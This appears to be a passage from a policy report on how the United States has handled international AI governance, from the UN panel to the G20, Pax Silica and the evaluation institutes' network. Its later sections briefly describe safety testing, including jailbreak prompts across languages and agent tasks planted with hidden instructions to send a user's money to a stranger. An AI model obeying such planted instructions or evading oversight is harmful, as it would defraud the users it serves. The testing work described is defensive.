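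American officials have better reason to worry about what might come later. The resolution instructs the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and Guterres openly wants regulatory frameworks. These understandings could become the basis for a treaty, or put political pressure on governments that refuse one. But the United States could still decline to join a treaty.

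Another reply is that one country's rules may not protect it from another country's AI. Spain's delegate said after the February vote that AI creates an interdependence requiring frameworks "that no State can build by itself". The US government used to agree. In 2024, Vice President Kamala Harris argued in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* that "technology with global impact, such as AI, requires global action". National law may be enough for copyright or child protection, but it cannot force a foreign developer to secure a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks across borders. Developing countries also appeal to sovereignty, as the Group of 77 did in August 2025 while supporting the UN bodies. For a country with no leading AI company, a seat at the UN may be the best way to influence rules that will affect it either way.

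The claim that AI lies outside the UN's mandate is hard to reconcile with US actions there in 2024. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) welcomed that year's American-drafted resolution on AI as a historic step. That December, the United States planned a ministerial briefing on AI as a signature event of its Security Council presidency, according to the United Nations meeting notice. A new administration may change American policy, but that does not narrow the UN's mandate.

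In its February statement, the United States told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. AI affects all of these, and human rights was one of the four themes in Geneva. Military AI is closest to the UN's security work, but Kratsios rejected international control there too when the Security Council discussed it. Russia's objection in the same debate was more limited. Its delegate doubted that the Council's mandate covered AI in general and complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Council, but wanted the UN as a whole to coordinate work on AI.

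The doubt about the UN's competence is more persuasive. The Stimson Center observes that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the Panel's own first report found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, or about two or three times between annual reports. A UN regulator would also need technical facts about unreleased models, which it could get only from the companies or from national testing bodies.

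The Panel has an easier job, since it only reviews existing research. The resolution also bars UN employees from serving on it, so its members come from outside the organisation. Slow procedures may make its reports out of date, and its shorter thematic briefs can only partly correct this. The risk of delay is a reason not to rely on the Panel for warnings about the newest models, but it is a weak reason to vote against creating it.

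Rules that slow innovation can do harm. If they delay a useful medical tool, for example, patients may suffer. Kratsios argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches the largest companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he said the world had abandoned for decades. But he gave no example of a UN body delaying an AI product, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue imposes any burden on companies. They could slow companies only indirectly, by persuading national governments to regulate.

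Credible evidence from the Panel might instead help AI adoption, if people believed it. According to Common Dreams, Guterres argued in New Delhi that "policy cannot be built on guesswork", and he presented the Panel as a source of facts that countries could share. Kratsios himself named a lack of public trust as one of two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* adds that companies working across borders already face different rules and compliance costs, which they would still face if the UN did nothing.

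The criticism that the UN dwells on fear is also only partly fair. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' priority is close to what Kratsios says developing countries need, although he would prefer that they get it through American exports.

Lovelace stated the fear of capture most directly, saying the United States would not cede authority to international bodies "that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" seeking to impose surveillance societies. The Panel has some protection against this because no more than two of its members may share a nationality. China's two experts, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing, hold 5% of the seats. The American members are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining, and the linguist Martha Palmer.

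A limit on numbers does not make any particular expert independent, as Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov illustrates. As a more practical remedy, Britain's delegate asked the Panel to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Outsiders could then check for undue influence while the Panel kept working.

American absence may also make capture easier. CSIS warns that the United States is leaving a leadership vacuum at the UN that China appears ready to fill. The administration could answer that taking part would lend authority to a body it does not trust. CSIS partly supports that answer, since it expects American rejection to substantially reduce the Dialogue's near-term relevance. But 163 delegations still came to Geneva. If other governments keep treating the UN's AI work as legitimate, the United States would give up influence over it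 by boycotting it, and the work could still do harm.

### What the United States has left, and what it has kept

Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* reports that Trump has directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies and to cut funding for others. In July 2025 the administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. This departure bears directly on AI because UNESCO later helped to screen the candidates for the Panel. The United States remains in the UN and the ITU.

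The United States also continues to support UN work on cybersecurity. In the same October 2025 statement in which it called UN control of AI counterproductive, the US delegation said it was important for member states to keep promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about the UN's working group on digital security. It also recognised the significance of the Global Mechanism, the body set up to replace that group, but insisted that the new body must not add exorbitant costs to the UN budget.

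Russia told the Security Council that the Global Mechanism's mandate includes AI, and that governments should discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks there. If other members accept that reading, the United States will be discussing one of the main frontier AI risks at the UN as part of cybersecurity, although its own statements treat cybersecurity and AI as separate subjects.

The administration still works with some multilateral bodies outside the UN's AI work. In August 2025 Kratsios promoted American AI exports at a ministerial meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum that includes China (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). In New Delhi he listed a new World Bank fund among the programmes that would help developing countries pay for American AI. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a step that Brookings'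 *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls noteworthy after the American refusal to endorse the one in Paris.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms", and mentioned cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said officials were discussing the idea but had not decided what to do.

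Helberg's examples of frontier risk include cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of human control. He may not have meant the list to be complete, but Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation nine months earlier, so it is not safe to assume that Helberg meant to include loss of control. He spoke of partners and did not indicate that the coordination would take place at the UN.

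### Opposition from inside

The United States plainly meets the access condition, one of the three for forum shopping, because it has a seat, a vote and enough experts to staff any meeting. It is harder to show that it has another venue for the same issue. A programme to export American AI does not replace a panel that reviews evidence about AI's effects, even if officials present the programme as the better policy. Cyberattacks are a closer match, since both the UN and a group of allies could discuss them. But the United States is still using the UN for that issue, and by Helberg's account it had not yet settled on an alternative.

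The evidence that the United States chose between forums based on expected outcomes is mixed. Officials explained their reasons in public, and Lovelace said the administration would instead support "like-minded nations working together". But the United States had no history of defeat on AI in the General Assembly comparable to its deadlock over patents in WIPO. The American government's preferences changed before its chances of winning votes there did. Since losing by 117 to 2, it also expects to be outvoted, which is the more usual reason to avoid the Assembly.

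The US administration seems to accept multilateral work that spreads American technology or protects networks, and to refuse work that could lead to international rules for AI. A general dislike of international organisations could explain much of its record without any comparison of AI venues, including the lone vote over the Commonwealth of Independent States and the departure from UNESCO. But it does not explain why the administration joined the consensus on cybersecurity, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and promoted American exports through APEC.

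The only US action that counts as exit is its absence from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. Since then, the United States has demanded a vote, explained its objections and sent a speaker to Geneva. It is opposing from inside the UN, which is close to the middle ground between exit and voice that Morse and Keohane describe. This could become forum shopping on a particular issue, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, if Washington took that issue to its allies and stopped pursuing it at the UN.

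In the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Judging by the February figures, the United States could not defeat a renewal by voting against it. It might do more damage by withholding money, because the resolution gives the two bodies staff support only "within existing resources" and otherwise relies on voluntary contributions.

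## Like-minded groupings: the G7, the OECD and the American supply-chain coalition

Lauren Lovelace used the phrase "like-minded nations" in explaining the American vote against the UN Panel. The phrase also appears in the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published seven months earlier. The plan does not define it, and governments have used it in two senses.

In the older sense of the term, like-minded countries are democracies with similar values, such as the G7 members and most of the OECD. According to Kraus, the G7 countries and several like-minded governments founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Its 15 founding members pledged to develop AI responsibly and respect the OECD's AI Principles.

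In the newer sense, "like-minded" countries share an economic interest. Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. Japan is a member, and its foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) describes the coalition's aim as cooperation "among like-minded countries" on AI supply chains. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, also belong, while Canada, a G7 democracy, attended the launch only as an observer. According to *Pax Silica*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, control of bottlenecks explains the membership better than shared values do. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

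### The AI Action Plan's international chapter

The plan's third part, on diplomacy and security, includes a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The section lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. According to the plan, too many international efforts on AI have promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" with cultural agendas at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

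The heading covers only the last complaint, Chinese influence. China does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, so its influence is an unlikely reason to object to their work. The complaint about codes of conduct fits the G7's Hiroshima code much better. Kraus notes that the code touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change, which the administration wants to remove from the US government's own guidance on AI risk. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said that the code drew heavily on promises that leading AI companies had made to the Biden White House. Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race* likewise concludes that regulation and codes of conduct seem to annoy the administration more than Chinese influence does.

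The plan's one recommendation under this heading is that the State and Commerce departments use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

Much of the rest of the chapter concerns trade. The government is to help companies sell complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It also wants allies to copy American export controls and not sell rivals what American firms are barred from selling. If allies "backfill", the plan proposes using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. It favours controls agreed among a limited group of countries over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". The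 Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* criticises the tone of these proposals, saying that partners appear largely as customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance.

The chapter treats frontier risk mostly as a domestic task. CAISI is to work with the companies and other US agencies to test whether American models could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The plan mentions no foreign partner for these tests. It calls working with allies on biosecurity "essential", so that companies making synthetic DNA abroad also screen their orders and customers, but it does not name a venue for that work.

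### The G7 and the OECD since 2025

The G7 had begun to change its approach to AI before the plan came out. In June 2025, its leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that it never used the word "safety". The leaders promised to increase the use of AI, meet its demand for energy and help small businesses adopt it. Their main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. They did not mention biological threats, which the G7 had asked companies in 2023 to test for.

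Kraus considers the Trump administration the chief cause of this change. It had threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, and Trump had talked of annexing Canada, the summit's host. Other leaders may have wanted to avoid another argument over AI. But European governments also had their own reasons to talk less about risk, and had moved in that direction earlier. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could kill it.

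France hosted the next summit, at Évian, from 15 to 17 June 2026. It invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies, who discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, which called for AI systems suited to a child's age, joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and compatible rules in place of separate national ones. The call for compatible rules seems to conflict with Kratsios's argument in New Delhi, four months earlier, that AI governance must be local. The United States can evidently accept common rules when it cares about the subject and trusts the group.

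The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, which could include frontier risks. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although the G7 had updated its reporting framework a month earlier, around the time of a meeting of digital ministers. The framework now draws on more sources of data, and its supporters are encouraging companies to use the OECD's existing classification of incidents.

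The leaders may have stayed silent because the United States dislikes codes of conduct, or because the French government wanted to court the companies at the lunch. The technical work has continued without the leaders' public support. Since companies report voluntarily, that support was one of the few pressures on them to take part.

The United States has remained in the OECD, which runs the reporting framework. The OECD's database of national AI policies includes both the AI Action Plan and an executive order on AI from Trump's first term. Inclusion does not show that either side approves of the other's policies, and the plan criticises, in general terms, the AI work of a group of bodies that includes the OECD. But the administration has found the organisation useful, or at least harmless. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* lists the OECD among the observers at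 the coalition's launch.

### The American presidency of the G20

The G20 includes China and Russia, so it is not a like-minded grouping in either sense. But the United States held its rotating presidency in 2026 and could set the agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that Washington had pared down the G20's programme, but it kept AI. Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hosted a meeting of technology and trade ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September.

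Before the G20 tech meeting, a White House official said that the United States would ask the other members not to create new institutions to govern AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) observes that the request concerned who could write rules and did not propose what the rules should be. *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (Geo News, 2026) adds that the United States pressed members to avoid new rules for AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video.

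According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the G20 ministers agreed on a statement covering six subjects: pro-innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains. They also agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which call on countries to invest in basic research, bring its results to market and make it easier to adopt trusted technology. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), an American lobby group for patent rights, praised the ministers for recognising the costs of delaying innovation as well as the risks of new technology.

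Chen (2026), writing in Chinese for Taiwan's Yam News, reports that under the principles, governments should write new laws only for problems that existing law does not cover, and should not set up separate AI regulators. The Commerce Department's summary includes neither point, so it is unclear how much of the American request was included in the agreed text.

China took part in the G20 innovation ministers' meeting and accepted the result. According to *G20 Innovation Ministers' Meeting Held in North Carolina* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua told the meeting that China supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards. Jiang also met the head of the American delegation. Chen suggests that China could easily agree not to create a new regulator, because it already governs AI largely through existing agencies such as its internet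 regulator.

This weakens Lovelace's objection that authoritarian governments might influence the UN bodies. Seven months after the vote, the administration negotiated AI principles with two such governments and celebrated the consensus. The important difference seems to be that the United States controlled the agenda in Chapel Hill but not at the UN.

Of the American actions described so far, the use of the G20 presidency comes closest to forum shopping. The UN Dialogue and the G20 both deal with how governments should regulate AI, the United States has a seat in each, and its officials said beforehand what they wanted from the G20. However, the United States received the presidency by rotation and had to give up nothing at the UN to use it.

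The G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume of essays for the meeting, includes "super intelligence" under its technology theme. One frontier risk has already reached the G20 through the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Stan reports that in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting the board's chair warned G20 finance ministers about AI-driven cyber risk, calling it the most immediate threat to financial stability.

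### Pax Silica and the AI opportunity statement

Pax Silica has grown quickly. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. BowerGroupAsia counts six, saying that Israel attended the launch but did not sign. Ten more signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina and the EU, joined at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Two months earlier, a senior American official had criticised the EU's technology rules in Brussels. The summit brought the total to 24 signatories, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan supports the coalition's principles through a separate joint statement.

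The *Pax Silica Declaration* says its signatories will cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and software. They want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology and respond together to dumping and overcapacity. The text does not mention China, but these are familiar American and European complaints about Chinese industrial policy. The declaration is not binding, and most of its verbs are soft, such as "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor".

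In practice the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends this hub-and-spoke arrangement on the grounds that each country can contribute what it does best, such as refining minerals or packaging chips. One early project is a digital system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through ports, starting in Panama. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each.

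The United States and 34 others signed a separate text from the June summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support "pro-growth" regulation that lets companies test and deploy AI, and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also hope to attract private investment and explore exporting AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement's wording is milder and includes no call for governments to repeal laws, which may be why so many could sign. The signatories end by listing entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as shared values, but not democracy or human rights.

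Neither text deals with frontier risk. The declaration mentions "frontier foundation models", but only as one part of the supply chain where the countries might work together. Its signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security but do not say how to establish that a system is trustworthy. Neither group of signatories commits to testing models, reporting incidents or warning the others about a dangerous capability.

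The proposal closest to a safety measure came from the UAE. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, it suggested a platform to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The immediate purpose is probably to reassure Washington that the chips will not reach China. But governments would need much the same information if they one day wanted to check compliance with limits on dangerous AI development.

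### Whether small groups move faster

The main argument for like-minded groupings is speed. The table lists the main texts from the meetings discussed here, with the Hiroshima code for comparison.

| Text | Parties | Main commitments | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 | Voluntary measures for AI developers | Tests for biological threats and self-replication; cybersecurity |
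| AI for Prosperity statement, June 2025 | G7 | Adoption, energy, help for small businesses | No measures |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains, investment security | No measures |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Pro-growth regulation, research, investment | No measures |
| Chapel Hill statement, September 2026 | G20 | Innovation policy, skills, intellectual property, standards, supply chains | None of the six subjects is safety |

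The Hiroshima code is the best evidence for the claim. The G7 governments produced a detailed text on dangerous capabilities in the same year they began talks. The UN took 17 months just to appoint the members of its scientific panel after agreeing to create it.

Pax Silica has gathered signatures just as quickly, but its results are less impressive. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible outcomes after the second summit and urged the administration to announce investments and start projects by the first anniversary, in December 2026. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wondered what the coalition had to offer without a public roadmap, and thought its funding small for its ambitions. The UN Panel, by contrast, published its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed it.

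The G20 statement also weakens the argument, because a group that included China, Russia and the EU reached consensus at a two-day meeting, presumably after some preparation. Governments do not need to be like-minded to agree quickly on a text that requires little of them. The G7 wrote the most demanding text in the table and, less than two years later, one that left out the same dangers. Its membership was the same, but the American government had changed. A small group can take up or drop a subject quickly when its most powerful member wants to.

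Another advantage of small groups is that larger ones sometimes adopt their work. For example, China accepted an outside body's ideas when the G20 used the OECD's AI Principles. Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the choice of forum matters less than people think. Turbov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. Contrary to expectations of a geopolitical split, it found the bodies converging on similar aims, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, even where their methods differed.

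That is encouraging for everyday AI policy but less so for frontier risk, which hardly features among the shared aims Turbov lists, apart from cooperation on security. A larger body can adopt a small group's safety rules only if the small group has written some, and the American-backed texts since 2025 contain almost none.

### Partners' access to American models

In the summer of 2026, many partners worried most about whether they could keep using American AI. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that in June, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department made the American company Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tanner and colleagues report that many of the coalition's signatories then sought reassurance that they would keep access to the most advanced American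 models.

America's partners had reason to feel misled. In the Pax Silica Declaration, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not explain what makes a partner trusted, how a government could lose that status or whom it could appeal to. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June had also ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models and asked companies only to provide access voluntarily before release.

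If a powerful model could help someone attack a power grid, a government may need to restrict it before consulting two dozen partners. But partners would find such a decision easier to accept if they had agreed beforehand on which capabilities are too dangerous to release, how to test for them and when access would resume. Pax Silica's members discuss none of these questions in their two texts. The lack of safety content is therefore a commercial problem for the coalition as well as a gap in its handling of frontier risk.

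It could also defeat the purpose of the export programme. The AI Action Plan warns that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to America's rivals. Participants in the July discussion said several firms were already combining American and Chinese models, or using Chinese ones where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

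## Technical standards and model testing as a venue

A common way of measuring models would have let Washington and its partners argue from the same facts about who should keep access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it would not have settled the dispute. The Trump administration supports international work on measurement even though it rejects global governance of AI, and China is active in this work too. Both countries' efforts are often called "standards", a word that covers several activities.

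### Three meanings of "standards"

In the narrowest sense, a standard is a method of measurement that sets which questions to put to a model, how much help to give it, and how to score the answers. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model, by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model's hacking skills together and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the weights were still unreleased.

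Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models, according to UK AISI's summary. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model beat the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. The two institutes produced evidence about one open-weight model in under two weeks, without having to negotiate with China, whereas a UN meeting could have debated for years whether such models are a cyber danger. The institutes could not decide what anyone should do about the result, so testing replaced only the fact-finding part of a political venue's work.

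A formal standard is a document that a recognised organisation adopts under fixed procedures. The main organisations for AI standards are the ITU, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Their standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules governments must, with some exceptions, base their technical regulations on relevant international standards.

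Facial recognition shows how a technical standard can replace a political negotiation. Semafor reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries have since adopted as policy. They took these rules from a technical process, without first negotiating privacy or police powers in a political assembly. But Chinese influence does not always produce contested rules. Semafor reports that China also led the drafting of new UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers backed.

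A standard can also be whatever most people already use, and the United States and China can set one this way without winning a vote. Semafor compares China's cheap open-weight models with its solar panels and electric vehicles, which set industry norms by selling in large numbers. The American AI export programme relies on the same effect. A government that builds public services on one country's models also adopts many of the developer's choices about what the models refuse to do and how they treat political topics.

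Suppliers can lock users in less easily with AI models than with railways, because anyone with an open model's weights can alter it. Some governments are also avoiding reliance on a single supplier. Tanzania is developing a model that local companies can build on with either American or Chinese technology, and Cameroon is piloting a model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

### The safety institute network after San Diego

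The safety institute network works on measurement. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped "safety" from the group's name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and reports that the ten members stayed the same.

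American officials described the same work in more political terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to pursue the AI Action Plan's aims for international bodies, including countering authoritarian influence. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network.

The network's publications suggest that more than its name has changed. In February 2026 the members listed eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should have a clear objective, report enough detail for others to repeat the test, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. These are sensible rules for testing almost anything, and none concerns a particular danger. The members left open whether a test should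 start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm.

The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), under the network's new acronym, NAAIMES. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models on behalf of businesses and governments. Under the guidance, an evaluator should first define the ability in question, then choose an existing test that measures it, and check that leading models do not all score near the top. The next step is elicitation, or finding the prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who skips it may mistake the effect of a badly worded prompt for a lack of ability. If another AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

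The guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), and propensity tests, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

These gaps are serious for frontier risk. An uplift study is the most direct way to learn whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a propensity test could show whether a model tends to evade human oversight. Interpreting results is also out of scope, although the founders had made it one of their aims. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run these first, and the members may cover other kinds later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions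 in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

CAISI had considerable influence on the network's guidance. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and the guidance builds most heavily on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated tests. NIST wrote that draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. Through the network, American advice became the advice of ten governments, counting the EU as one, without a treaty.

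### What the joint tests have covered

CAISI has been less involved in the network's joint tests. When it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it helped to lead a pilot exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 for the network's launch in November 2024. The other nine members ran the next two exercises without it.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The institutes took 699 English prompts from public collections and translated most of them into nine languages, including Mandarin, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. The institutes gave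 the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

The safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but the results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and those for intellectual property were the strongest. In several languages, the models sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions. These figures are only indicative, because the testing used two models, few graders and one run per language. The institutes were more interested in the lessons for testing methods, such as the need to adapt prompts to each culture and to keep people checking the automated grader.

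The third exercise tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the part on cyberattacks. For fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled 158 tasks and ran them with simulated tools, in nine languages, on two models. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a set of tweets, one of which included a password.

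*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agents had some trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea therefore ran a follow-up test with 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. The network had thus led two of its members to work together on a problem that neither the United States nor China had put on the agenda.

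The members have unequal influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the language exercise as "extractive collaboration" from Kenya's point of view. Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures, and it had no documented right to repeat the test. Japan and Australia, by contrast, ran their own versions of parts of the exercise. Kenya had more say in the agent exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

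Only the cyberattack tests deal directly with a frontier risk, and none of the three exercises examined biological weapons or the evasion of human control. CAISI has done its more sensitive foreign testing with only one member of this small network of friendly governments, Britain. The two countries' institutes tested a model together before its release in late 2024, as NIST recorded at the time, and tested Kimi K3 in 2026.

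### CAISI's remit and Executive Order 14409

CAISI's instructions explain some of this selectiveness. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to write guidelines for securing AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI", and CAISI has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still write "AI".

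NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both testing and advocacy among the centre's duties. The centre leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks"; the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of human control. It also assesses rival countries' systems, opposes burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and works to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

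A foreign government could reasonably doubt the measurements of an agency that has to promote its own country's industry. So far the published results do not look crudely biased. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as equal to that of a four-month-old Anthropic model, and a biased agency would probably have reported a bigger American lead.

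CAISI's testing depends on agreements with the companies. CAISI signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see the full extent of a dangerous ability, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

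Less than a month later, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the lead on early access to other agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, among others. The agencies were to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

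The administration finished the voluntary framework for this access on 3 August. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside reviewer to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the models, while the government keeps the final decision.

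CAISI still seems to have a part in this system. In August, Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the order's arrangements would connect to CAISI's testing or run alongside it. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described CAISI as playing a role in the framework. Reuters also relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

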